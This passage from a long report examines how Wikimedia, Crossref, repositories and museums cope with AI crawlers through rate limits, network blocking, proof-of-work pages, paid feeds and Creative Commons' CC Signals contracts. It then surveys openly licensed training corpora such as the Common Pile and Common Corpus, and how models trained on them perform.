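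Institutions therefore give better terms to clients that identify themselves. In March 2026 Wikimedia announced limits across all its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data (Wikimedia Foundation's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026)). At the end of 2025, about a third of API requests were automated and came from clients that had not logged in. The Wikimedia Foundation wants to reduce that share and expects the limits to affect only a few volunteers' tools. Some volunteers disagree, including PMG (2026), who at a 2024 conference had recommended a set of tools for describing files on Commons and now complains that rate limits hamper every one of them.

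Institutions can also set limits by how much work each request creates for their servers. Crossref, which runs a database of information about scholarly papers, began doing this in July 2026. According to its *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026), the change affects only a few users, who send many complex requests from several addresses. Such limits would also have suited the Wikidata query service, where counting requests did not reveal the scraper that mattered.

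Download limits also restrict copying that the institution has promised to allow. Wikimedia's robot policy of April 2025 asked automated clients to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. At that speed a terabyte takes 3.7 days, and Commons holds hundreds of terabytes, so a full copy would take years. HaeB objected because Wikimedia's principles support the right to copy its projects and start an independent version. That right protects volunteers if the Foundation runs the projects badly, but they can use it only if they can get the files.

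Blocking by address is cruder. One of Weinberg's respondents refused all traffic from Alibaba's cloud servers, which is fairly safe because few people browse from a data centre. Others blocked everyone in Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia noticed a surge of apparently human visits in May and June 2025, much of it from Brazil, and later attributed a large part of it to bots built to avoid detection. Blocking Brazil would also have shut out Wikipedia's readers and editors there.

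The digital rights group EFF advises site owners to start with measures that don't require telling people from bots. Site owners can keep ready-made copies of pages, and turn pages that rarely change into plain files that the server can send without querying its database. These measures probably don't inconvenience readers. They work well for a collection of finished documents, but much less well for a catalogue or query service, where almost every request is different.

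### Default blocking by a network provider

Many institutions let a company such as Cloudflare decide which requests to accept. A swarm that looks like a few odd visits to one museum is easier to recognise across all the sites whose traffic Cloudflare relays. Cloudflare scores each request by its address, technical characteristics and behaviour, then lets it through, blocks it or sets the visitor a test. In July 2025 it made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers. This block does not depend on the crawler's cooperation, unlike the refusals Cloudflare writes into customers' robots.txt files.

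Respondents to Weinberg's survey generally saw improvements. One still saw spikes in traffic but said none had harmed the site since. Others could not independently check how well the service worked, and worried that the company's defences would become a target because so many sites relied on them. A respondent on Amazon's cloud noted that the bots ran there too, so the collection was in effect paying Amazon to deal with bots that Amazon also hosted.

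The provider also makes mistakes that the institution can't correct. When Cloudflare mistook a school for a bot, the collection's version of the service didn't let it exempt the school's address, so it had to tell the school to contact Cloudflare. Most people blocked by mistake probably just leave.

Blocking AI crawlers by default is itself a problem for commons institutions. A newspaper that sells its articles would probably choose to block them anyway, but a small archive that publishes its scans under CC BY might block crawlers it would have admitted, because nobody there changed a setting.

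### Proof-of-work pages

Institutions that can't or won't route their traffic through a large company can use Anubis, free software that makes a visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before the page loads. The programmer Xe Iaso released it in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's code server.

Anubis sends the browser a short script and a random string of characters. The script adds a number to the end of the string and computes a hash, a fixed-length code that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It tries one number after another until the hash starts with enough zeros. The server computes only one hash to check the answer, then gives the browser a pass that lasts a week by default.

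Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so finding a hash with four leading zeros takes 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 attempts on average. The figures below assume that a laptop's browser computes 200,000 hashes per second, an old phone's browser computes 20,000, and a crawler's faster program computes two million on a rented processor core costing four cents an hour.

| Zeros required | Average attempts | Reader on a laptop | Reader on an old phone | Crawler, a million pages with a new puzzle for each |
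|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds | 9 core-hours, $0.36 |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 5 seconds | 52 seconds | 146 core-hours, $5.80 |
| 6 | 16.8 million | 84 seconds | 14 minutes | 2,330 core-hours, $93 |

Even these estimates for crawlers are too high, because a crawler can keep its pass as a browser does and solve only one puzzle for all million pages. If the site ties each pass to an address and the crawler uses 10,000 addresses, it must solve 10,000 puzzles, which at four zeros takes about five and a half minutes on one core. Harder puzzles don't help, since every extra zero multiplies the reader's wait by 16 along with the crawler's work. Readers with the slowest devices wait longest, and by chance about one reader in 20 waits more than three times the average.

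Yet Anubis does stop crawlers. OSnews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* reports figures from Bart Piotrowski, an administrator at GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux. GNOME's site received 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours, and only 3% passed the puzzle. Some of the other 97% may have come from people who gave up or whose browsers don't run scripts, but most surely came from bots.

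Anubis probably stops simple crawlers because they download a page's text without running its scripts, so they can't begin the puzzle. In practice, it tests whether a visitor is using a full browser. To pass, a crawler's operator has to run one, which takes more computing than the puzzle does. At two seconds of processor time per page, a million pages would cost about $22. The need for a full browser deters someone who is copying everything indiscriminately with simple tools. It won't deter an operator who wants a particular site, and the protection will weaken as more crawlers run full browsers.

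The Free Software Foundation (FSF) refuses to use Anubis, although crawler swarms have hit its own sites too. In July 2025 it argued that a program that performs calculations the user does not want is a form of malware, and it compared Anubis's puzzle to cryptocurrency mining. Anubis is free software, but the FSF objected that sites using it pressure people into running a program they have not chosen. The FSF instead relies on a small team of administrators to block offending traffic.

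On Anubis's waiting page, its maintainers call the tool a compromise. They argue that one visitor will hardly notice the computation but that it adds up for a mass scraper. They describe the puzzle as a placeholder until they get better at recognising automated browsers. They have also added a check that needs no JavaScript, which removes part of the FSF's objection. The arithmetic doesn't support their claim about scrapers, at least at difficulties a reader would put up with. But I think the FSF's comparison with malware goes too far, since the visitor asked for the page and the computation usually takes less than a second. The maintainers' better argument is that without some barrier these sites would often be offline for everyone.

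### Who else gets blocked

A defence that looks for unusual behaviour also catches people who browse in unusual ways. Readers who turn off scripts for security, or who use old computers with old browsers, may not be able to pass a proof-of-work page. Blind readers have the most trouble with tests that ask them to pick out pictures, and the audio versions are often hard to understand. Weinberg notes that such tests are getting harder for people to solve. AI models can already solve many of them, so the visitors who fail are increasingly human.

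Blocking also affects programs that serve readers. COAR (2025) found that repositories that blocked machine access also shut out scholarly aggregators, indexing services and directories, which are how most people find a repository's papers. Google's crawler usually gets through because every provider recognises it and most site owners want it. A firewall can't distinguish a new search engine's crawler from any other unknown program collecting pages, so blocking tends to protect established search engines from competition. Researchers who collect pages to study the web have the same problem, and less time and money to ask each site for an exemption.

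COAR responded with a guide for repository managers on which defences work and whom they obstruct (UKSG, *Mitigating the impact of AI bots*, 2026). COAR concluded when it announced the guide that there is no "silver bullet" (Goldenberg-Hart, in *Dealing with AI Bots*).

The losses to web archives are the hardest to repair. Amell quotes the programmer Eric Hellman, who reported that Cloudflare's blocking had stopped the Internet Archive from saving pages from MIT Press, a leading open access publisher. MIT Press publishes its open access books for anyone to read, so it probably did not mean to keep them out of an archive.

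*The New York Times* confirmed in early 2026 that it blocks the Internet Archive's crawlers, and *The Guardian* has limited what the archive makes available of its articles. Both worry that AI companies will take their journalism from the Wayback Machine. Reddit restricted the Wayback Machine in August 2025 for the same reason, saying that AI companies had already copied its posts from there.

Their worry is reasonable, since anyone who can read an archive can also copy it. But if the archive can't save a page today and the publisher changes it tomorrow, nobody can go back to the original. A better remedy would be for the archive to keep saving pages and limit bulk downloads from its own servers. The archive has its own reasons to limit them. Amell's report describes a brief worldwide interruption in 2023, when a badly behaved bot tried to download the archive's scanned text in bulk.

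Login pages are the least selective defence against crawlers. Weinberg's respondents were reluctant to use them because they wanted people to have free access to the collections, and because many of their partners use automated tools that can't log in. They considered logins mainly for sensitive material, such as collections from Indigenous communities.

### What still reaches a training corpus

Like an opt-out, blocking does not remove copies that already exist. It does make it harder to collect new pages, which at first exist only at their original address.

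How much a corpus loses when a site blocks or slows crawlers depends on whether developers can get the text another way. A corpus loses almost nothing when Wikipedia slows crawlers, because Wikipedia's dumps contain the current text of every article, and Wikimedia prefers that developers use the dumps or its paid feed. University repositories often have no bulk download, so if one blocks all crawlers, the theses it adds this year may not reach any open corpus, although those it added five years ago are probably in several.

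Blocking also affects some developers more than others. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself, so a firewall can stop it with a single rule. Open projects such as Ai2's Olmo rely heavily on Common Crawl. A company that runs disguised browsers from many addresses is much harder to stop. A repository that blocks every crawler it can recognise will therefore keep its newest papers from developers who publish their training data, while some developers who don't publish theirs will still get the papers. The repository can avoid this by admitting Common Crawl at a modest rate, after checking that requests come from Common Crawl's published addresses.

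## Paid feeds and contracts for bulk access

Institutions that are willing to share their text with developers but can't afford unlimited crawling can charge companies for fast delivery of the whole collection in a tidy format, or require them to accept terms first. The text stays free to read and reuse. Open licences allow these arrangements because they let people copy a work but don't oblige the host to supply copies at any particular speed. Licences such as CC BY-SA also permit commercial use, so the host may charge.

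### What Wikimedia sells

The Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, has been running since January 2022. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) describes three products:

- The On-demand API returns the latest version of a single article.
- The Snapshot API supplies a whole language edition as one file, updated every hour. The free dumps come out about twice a month.
- The Realtime API streams edits as they happen.

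Customers also get cleaner data. Programs often fail to read the tables and citations in Wikipedia's markup language, and Enterprise now delivers both as labelled data. Enterprise also scores articles on how badly they need more sources and how unreliable their existing sources look. A developer could use these scores to decide which articles to repeat in a training mix.

In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time. They joined Google, Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although customers may choose to stay anonymous.

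In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise earned $8.3 million, up from $3.4 million the year before, and spent $4.4 million. It had 13 customers, some of whom were on trials or paying in kind. It made its first full-year profit and finished repaying the Foundation's investment. But it brought in only 4% of the Foundation's record revenue that year, according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. Reddit, whose users' posts are not under an open licence, can charge far more. TechInformed notes that it agreed in February 2024 to give Google structured access to posts for training, and Reuters reported a price of about $60 million a year.

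Another purpose of the service is to move heavy users off the public servers. The Foundation says long-term contracts have helped reduce the burden of scraping, but gives no figures.

Volunteers have had several worries about the service since the Foundation announced it in 2021:

- **Dependence on large companies.** The Foundation has capped Enterprise at 30% of its total revenue, a rule it made formal policy in May 2025. The cap is a distant one. If the Foundation's other income stayed the same, Enterprise could grow about tenfold before reaching it.
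- **Who the customers are.** The Foundation reviews every paying customer for human rights risks and notifies its trustees in advance of large or unusual contracts. Volunteers can't check these judgements when the customer is anonymous.
- **Whose needs come first.** Engineers who build tools for paying customers are not building them for editors or for people who use the free dumps.
- **Profit from unpaid work.** The licence already lets companies profit from Wikipedia for nothing, so the fee recovers some money that the Foundation would otherwise not receive.

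The third worry is the most serious, because the dumps could slowly get worse without anyone deciding to withdraw them.

### When a developer pays instead of scraping

A rough calculation shows which developers have a reason to buy. The Foundation does not publish its prices, so the calculation uses $640,000 a year, Enterprise's revenue divided by its number of customers, though the largest companies probably pay much more. It also assumes that an engineer costs $250,000 a year, that 500,000 of Wikipedia's 65 million articles change each day, and that scraping costs $22 per million pages, the same as for a crawler that uses a full browser to get past Anubis.

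| Way of getting the text | Computing | Engineers | Fee | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free dump, used twice a year | Almost nothing | $62,500 | None | $62,500 |
| Scraping every article daily | $522,000 | $500,000 | None | $1,022,000 |
| Scraping only articles that changed | $4,000 | $500,000 | None | $504,000 |
| Paid feed | Almost nothing | $125,000 | $640,000 | $765,000 |

A company that only wants Wikipedia for pretraining should take the free dump, because a model that trains for months gains little from hourly updates. A company whose assistant answers questions from current articles can't rely on a dump that is two weeks old. Competent engineers there would watch Wikimedia's free public stream of recent edits and fetch only the articles that had changed, which costs $261,000 less than the paid feed. The feed is still cheaper than scraping everything daily.

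The company will therefore pay if it expects blocked requests, missed corrections and bad publicity to cost it more than $261,000 a year. That is an easy decision for Google or Microsoft, but a start-up would probably keep scraping or use Enterprise's free tier. Rate limits also help to sell the feed, because each limit that Wikimedia places on anonymous requests makes scraping less reliable, even if Wikimedia set the limit for another reason.

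Few other commons institutions could sell a feed on these terms. Developers don't need hourly updates to a university's old theses, so a repository could offer them little beyond a clean file, which many repository managers feel they should give away.

### Stack Exchange's data dump

Wikimedia sells faster access to its content but has kept its free dumps. The company that runs the programming site Stack Overflow and the other question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network has gone further and restricted the free copy. Users of these sites publish their posts under CC BY-SA, and for years the company uploaded a full copy of the posts to the Internet Archive every three months. It stopped in 2023, at a time when its management wanted AI companies to pay, and resumed after users protested.

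Stack Overflow sold access to its users' posts through a paid API to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI in May. Some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest at the OpenAI deal, and the company restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. In July it moved its public data dump to its own site, where anyone who wants the file must log in and tick a box agreeing not to use it to train a large language model. The only penalty the company mentions for passing the file on for that purpose is losing access to future dumps.

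Stack Exchange has more to sell than Wikimedia because its terms of service give the company a licence to use posts commercially, separate from CC BY-SA. Wikimedia has no such licence from its volunteers, so it can sell only delivery of the content.

The tick box probably does little to keep posts out of training corpora. Volunteers have re-uploaded newer dumps to the Internet Archive, as CC BY-SA allows, and developers who download those copies never see the box. It mostly restrains people who read and follow the terms, such as university researchers. They need the dump more than large companies do, since those companies can buy API access.

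### Charging for each page

Pay-to-crawl systems automatically charge programs for fetching pages, so an institution doesn't need a sales team to sell access. Creative Commons' *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) lists the problems these systems are meant to solve, including hosting costs and the loss of website visitors to AI search.

Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, its system for charging crawlers, in July 2025. The site owner sets one price per request and decides whether each crawler gets free access, must pay or is blocked. When a crawler that must pay requests a page, Cloudflare responds with the price and the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. Crawlers sign their requests cryptographically so that nobody can charge requests to another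 company.

An archive with 50,000 pages that charges a tenth of a cent per page would earn $50 from one complete crawl, or $6,000 a year if ten companies crawled it every month. That might cover a small hosting bill but not a salary. At this price, a million pages would cost a crawler $1,000, about 45 times the computing cost of fetching them with a disguised browser. Unless Cloudflare gets much better at recognising disguised crawlers, only operators who want to stay on good terms with site owners will pay.

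Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a machine-readable format for publishers' licensing terms, covers more kinds of terms but has no mechanism of its own for blocking crawlers. The RSL Collective released version 1.0 in December 2025. Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) explains that a publisher can ask for credit, payment per crawl, or payment per inference, meaning each time a model uses the material to produce an answer. One option permits free reuse in return for visible credit and a working link.

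Creative Commons worked with the RSL Collective to add another option, a "good faith monetary or in-kind contribution" to the material or its wider ecosystem. A company could meet this by funding a shared project instead of paying one website. But RSL only lets a publisher state its terms. To enforce them, the publisher still needs a server that blocks crawlers that ignore them, and payment per inference would also require the developer to report honestly how its model uses the text.

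Creative Commons' *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl* (December 2025) cautiously supports such systems, subject to seven principles. Network providers should not switch them on by default. Site owners should be able to slow heavy traffic instead of blocking it, charge different users differently, and accept collective payments. The systems should use open standards, without surveillance or restrictions on public-interest users. Declining to pay should not make a lawful use illegal, so a developer relying on fair use would not break the law merely by finding the text elsewhere. Cloudflare's system partly allows different treatment for different users, since a site owner can let chosen crawlers in free, but a researcher with a new, unknown crawler would have to ask each site for free access.

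### CC Signals

Creative Commons' largest project on AI, CC Signals, began as a set of requests and has become a draft contract. As SiliconANGLE's *Creative Commons introduces CC Signals framework for AI data use* (2025) reported, the organisation previewed it in June 2025 and expected an early version that November. Creative Commons proposed four signals, from which the steward of a collection would choose one:

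- **Credit.** The developer must give credit suited to the way it uses the material. At a minimum it cites the dataset it trained on, and where a system retrieves text to answer a question, the answer links to the collection.
- **Credit and direct contribution.** The developer must also support the steward with money or in kind. It sets the amount itself, in good faith, according to how much it uses and what it can afford.
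- **Credit and ecosystem contribution.** The support goes to the wider commons instead of the steward.
- **Credit and open.** The AI system must be open under the Open Source AI Definition or one of the two stricter classes of the Model Openness Framework, a separate scale for how much of a model its developer has released.

For example, a collection of Welsh folk songs could carry the third signal, and a company that trained on it might pay for new recordings in another small language. The signals did not limit the kind of training. Creative Commons wanted them to prompt developers to give something back, and kept the list short so that many institutions could make the same request together.

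It conceded that the signals would depend on willing developers. It was optimistic because crawlers had respected robots.txt for many years and people mostly follow Creative Commons licences without court action. Neither comparison is very reassuring. Compliance with robots.txt has become patchy, and breaking a licence at least risks a copyright claim, whereas a developer who trains under fair use can ignore a signal without legal risk.

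Many people who responded to the proposal were unpersuaded. In April 2026 Creative Commons summarised their feedback as "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". *Seven Questions about CC Signals*, a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, pointed out that Creative Commons' own CC BY licence already allows anyone to reuse a work for any purpose, and that authors can't revoke it. An author who added a signal to a CC BY article would therefore be asking for something they had already given away.

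Creative Commons' first reply, *Why CC Signals* (2025), defended CC signals as a path between a free-for-all and "an internet of paywalls". No early version appeared in November. In December 2025 Creative Commons described a pilot with Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, that would test ways of making the signals legally enforceable.

The redesign followed in May 2026, when Creative Commons announced a tool for "conditional access" to openly shared collections. The tool could place more conditions on heavy users and would place none on public-interest uses. The organisation also decided to require credit. Some of the legal and technical experts at a later workshop in London opposed the whole direction. Creative Commons' *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* records the decision to simplify the plans and develop the first tool with a few institutions.

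*Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026) describes the result as a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access through an API or dataset download. Groups considering early adoption met in Chicago on 2 and 3 November. Participants came from the Wikimedia Foundation, The Conversation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, MIT Open Learning, the Munch Museum in Oslo and Civic News Company. Creative Commons plans to release a public alpha version for testing in early 2027.

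If the Munch Museum adopted such a contract, a company would have to accept it before downloading the museum's image files. If the company broke the terms, the museum could sue for breach of contract without showing that training infringes copyright. A university studying brushwork would get the same files without the conditions. This is a large change from the 2025 version, under which the museum would have attached a signal to its website and relied on companies to respect it.

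Credit remains the hardest condition to define. Nobody can generally trace an answer written from a model's weights to a particular training document, so ordinary attribution, which names an author beside a copied work, does not fit. Creative Commons has introduced the concept of SourceConnection for the link it wants AI systems to keep with their sources. If SourceConnection follows the organisation's earlier proposals, a developer would identify the collections it trained on and link to them in answers built from retrieved pages. A collection named among thousands in training documentation would gain few readers, but a link beside an answer might bring some. The institution could check for that link by asking the chatbot questions.

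### Whether the contracts hold

A contract binds only those who agree to it. If a company scrapes a museum's public pages, or downloads a copy from someone else, the museum has no contract with that company. An institution that offers both a free complete copy and a contract will therefore probably sign only companies that want better service, as Wikimedia's customers do. If it withdraws the free copy to get more companies to sign, it hurts everyone else who used that copy, and an open licence may let the first customer republish the files.

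Creative Commons licences also limit what such a contract may contain. Someone who passes on a CC BY-SA work may not add terms that restrict recipients' rights under the licence. Volunteers own Wikipedia's text, so the Wikimedia Foundation distributes it under the licence, as any mirror site does. The Foundation can charge for speed, limit requests and cut off customers who don't pay, but it probably can't forbid customers to republish the articles or train a closed model on them. The Munch Museum has more freedom to set terms for its public-domain paintings, because it doesn't rely on anyone's licence to distribute them. The new contract will therefore be weakest for collections of other people's CC-licensed work, which are among the first it is meant to serve.

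American copyright law may defeat some of the remaining terms. The Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and contract claims arise under state law. Courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect. It reasoned that a contract affects only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone.
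- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court for New York rejected a claim by a lyrics website whose terms forbade copying. The court held that the claim was copyright in substance.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup in California dismissed X's attempt to use its terms against a company that scraped and sold public posts. He objected that X would in effect be running a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

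Genius and X both tried to control text that other people owned, and the Wikimedia Foundation and most repositories don't own the text they host either. A signed contract for a private feed is more like the contract in *ProCD* than a public web page's terms are. Terms about server load are safer still, because copyright doesn't cover overloading a machine. A term that forbids training on text the institution doesn't own is the most likely to fail.

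European law is clearer about which uses a contract can restrict. Under the 2019 copyright directive, a contract can't override the research exception for text and data mining, so a clause that stopped a university from mining a collection for scientific research would be unenforceable. The directive doesn't give the same protection to the general exception, which companies use. A European institution can therefore charge companies for uses that copyright would allow, if the companies sign a contract.

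Even a valid contract term can be hard to enforce. A museum that sued would have to prove the breach, which is difficult when developers keep their training corpora private. It would also have to prove its financial loss, which may be very small for material it otherwise gives away. The practical sanction is to end the customer's access, but this only affects customers who need future updates.

### Enclosure or its remedy

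Members of the open movement disagree about whether these contracts are desirable. Critics of conditional access call it enclosure, after the fencing of common land in England that shut out villagers who had grazed animals there. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher of online learning, quotes Creative Commons' own list of the dangers of pay-to-crawl and concludes that these dangers make it "unambiguously bad". He thinks the seven principles have no chance of protecting the open web.

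Creative Commons replies that access is already being restricted. It points to the Association for Computing Machinery, a society that publishes computer science research and now recommends CC BY-NC-ND to its authors, and to X, which put its API behind a paywall and so shut out researchers. Such measures treat a historian's program like a company's crawler, whereas a contract can set different terms for each. The organisation holds that "in some cases, conditional access is better than no access".

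The analogy with land supports both sides. The critics' best argument is that an encyclopedia article, unlike grass, isn't used up when a million companies copy it. But server capacity and staff time are limited, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom found that shared pastures and fisheries tend to last when the people who use them have rules about who may take how much. The same reasoning justifies charging for heavy traffic, but not telling a company what it may learn from a text after it has paid for the bandwidth.

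Creative Commons expects that any organisation offering bulk access could adopt the contract, whatever the licence on the material. This is another reason for caution, because a commercial publisher could use a respected nonprofit's standard terms to charge companies for text mining that the law already permits. Libraries have spent years opposing licences of this kind. The exemption for public-interest uses would reduce this risk, but someone has to decide who qualifies. A nonprofit that trains a model and publishes its weights is a difficult case here, as it is for opt-outs. The contract can at least forbid exempt users from passing the files to a company, where the licence on the material allows such a term.

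In September 2026, Creative Commons was still asking how boundaries that protect shared knowledge differ from enclosure. A workable test is whether someone who refuses the terms can still get the whole collection. Anyone who turns down Wikimedia Enterprise can download all of Wikipedia's text, so the fee pays for a service and doesn't enclose the text. Stack Exchange intends to withhold its full collection from those who refuse its terms, though volunteers' copies have so far kept the posts available. An institution that adopts the CC Signals contract will pass the test if it keeps a slower free copy, but then only companies that need speed or want to be seen to contribute will pay.

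## Corpora published for training

A commons institution can prepare a collection for AI training and publish it for others to download and inspect, as well as limiting the use of existing text through licences, opt-outs, blocks and paid feeds. Builders of these corpora try to use only works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. Earlier public datasets were compiled less carefully, and some are no longer available. Copyright complaints ended the distribution of Books3, a collection of books used to train several models, and led the maker of the Dutch model GEITje to withdraw it.

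### The main collections

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, and its partners built from 30 sources. They accepted any licence that lets people use a work for any purpose, which includes CC BY-SA but not the noncommercial or NoDerivatives licences. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger, multilingual collection led by Pleias, a French AI company. Harvard Law School Library's Institutional Data Initiative published Institutional Books, which contains volumes that Google scanned at Harvard. The main code corpus is the second version of BigCode's The Stack, which draws on Software Heritage's archive.

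| Corpus | Size | Contents | Languages | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes, about 1 trillion tokens | Papers, code, patents, court rulings, old books, wikis, video transcripts | English | Public domain and open licences |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Government records, old books and newspapers, papers, code, Wikipedia, Wikidata | Nine with at least 10 billion tokens each | Public domain and open licences |
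| Institutional Books | 242 billion tokens, 983,004 volumes | Harvard Library's scanned books | 254, with English about 44% of the text | Public domain, with extra terms of use |
| The Stack v2 | About 900 billion tokens | Source code | Over 600 programming languages | Permissive licences, and files with no licence |

The licences a corpus accepts can determine most of its contents. KL3M, another open corpus, also rejects CC BY-SA, and Kandpal and colleagues note that it consists almost entirely of government documents.

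Even Common Corpus is only a third the size of the mix Ai2 used for Olmo 3. But size matters less in languages where developers have so little good text that they repeat it many times in training, as Droste and colleagues did in German. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) offers 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained, along with English, German, Danish and code from existing sets, including Common Corpus. In September 2026 Harvard's initiative and the Boston Public Library released a dataset of newspapers from 1795 to 1930, with 1,473,635 scanned pages and over 16 billion tokens (Eben English, *Historical newspapers dataset released*, 2026).

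Wikimedia converts data it already publishes into forms that suit training. Wikipedia's raw files contain many templates, which are short codes that insert or format text, and a program that deletes the codes also loses the text they would insert. Common Corpus therefore uses files that Wikimedia Enterprise makes from the finished web pages, which include everything a reader sees. In April 2025 Wikimedia Enterprise also put English and French articles, divided into labelled fields, on Kaggle, a site for machine learning datasets.

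Wikidata needed more work because it stores facts as links between numbered items. With help from Wikimedia Deutschland, the Wikimedia movement's German branch, Pleias turned the whole database into plain text. The link between items Q41309 and Q171150 became "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". The text covers 300 languages and places the translations of each entry one after another, which Langlais and colleagues think may help a model connect languages.

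### How builders assemble a corpus

Crawlers miss much of the world's open text. Langlais and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a large corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped with Common Corpus. Much of the open material is in PDFs, library systems and official databases, where a crawler may collect only a paper's abstract. Libraries that offer whole collections as files save corpus builders much of the work of gathering this material. A university repository with no bulk download could help by providing one.

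Builders must then check licences, and the person who labelled a work may not own it. For example, uploading another person's lecture to YouTube and marking it CC BY does not place it under that licence. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering. To avoid it, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material and transcribed 1.1 million videos. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons markers and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a marker often covers only a photograph, not the article around it.

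Common Corpus is less strict than the Common Pile. It includes transcripts of two million videos labelled CC BY, and its compilers found most of its scientific papers through OpenAlex, a catalogue whose licence data Kandpal and colleagues consider too unreliable to use. A company that wants legal certainty would do better with the Common Pile, though Kandpal and colleagues accept that it probably includes some mislabelled works. A dataset's own licence does not provide that certainty. FineWeb's open licence, for example, covers the compilation, but the web pages remain under their authors' copyright.

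The Stack v2 includes files with no licence but leaves out copyleft code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains that the builders were unsure whether copyleft programmers would accept the use of their code in training. Code with no licence is normally under full copyright, so the dataset includes work by programmers who gave no permission to copy it while excluding work by those who gave conditional permission. The Common Pile uses only the openly licensed part of the dataset. The Stack v2 has more than three billion files, too many to check by hand, and *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examines its licensing risks and security flaws.

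Scans of old books and newspapers are images, so software must recognise the letters. Narrow columns and worn type cause many errors. Boston Public Library gives the example of a 1910 funeral notice in which the older software read "Clifford Prevost" as "Clifford a eyo". The new project first cut the pages into 83 million articles, advertisements and other pieces, then ran text recognition on each one. Its software is free, and a library can run it on a single powerful workstation.

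Corpus builders treat the remaining errors differently. Kandpal and colleagues discard documents whose words are too improbable for English. Pleias repairs them with a language model, which Langlais and colleagues concede may rewrite badly damaged pages more than it corrects them, so a corpus may contain fluent sentences that the author never wrote. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) take a more cautious approach to Harvard's books in *Institutional Books 1.0*. They publish the original text beside a cleaned version, where one exists, and give each book two quality scores, which average about 88 out of 100. This suits a library better because a historian can see what the software changed.

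Harvard's initiative also left duplicates in place, but listed the 41,366 volumes (3.8% of the collection) that were probably near-copies of others so that users could decide what to remove. Langlais and colleagues found so few duplicates in early tests of Common Corpus that they relied mainly on file records to remove them. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study that traces a model's behaviour to its training data, removed duplicates from Common Corpus again and dropped documents with too many stray symbols.

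Good records of training data make it possible to credit its sources. Each file in The Stack v2 carries Software Heritage's permanent identifier, the name of its repository, and the licences a scanner detected. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a tool that finds training files resembling generated code, so that a coding assistant could name their source and licence. The tool can't do this for a model whose developer keeps the training data private. Software Heritage hosts CodeCommons, a project to attach source and licence information to more training code.

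Removals are the hardest part to get right because a published corpus is soon copied many times. BigCode's opt-out works only if users update their copies. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that users must also follow the licence on every file, BigCode's access terms and Software Heritage's principles. A careful university will do all this, but a careless company probably won't, and BigCode has few ways to find out.

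### What the resulting models achieve

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens from the Common Pile. The first beat models of the same size and token count, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half the tests and did much better in coding. The second was competitive with Llama 2, even though the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

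These comparisons make the Common Pile look better than it is, because the rival models date from 2023 and 2024 and their developers each trained their models differently. For a fairer comparison, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each corpus, kept everything else the same, and averaged accuracy over 11 tests. The table also shows results for two of those tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible ending to an everyday scene.

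| Training corpus | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational pages from Common Crawl | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| MixtureVitae, mostly permissive text | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| C4, general web pages from 2019 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Comma, the filtered Common Pile | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Common Corpus, English part | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Both strictly open corpora did worse than C4, an old and lightly filtered web corpus. HellaSwag accounts for much of the difference. Kandpal and colleagues point out that it favors text about hobbies and sport, tutorials and personal blogs, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. Random guessing scores 0.25 on MMLU, so at this size the test separates only MixtureVitae from the rest. None of the 11 tests measures coding, where the Comma models were strongest, and nearly all are in English, which hides Common Corpus's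 main advantage.

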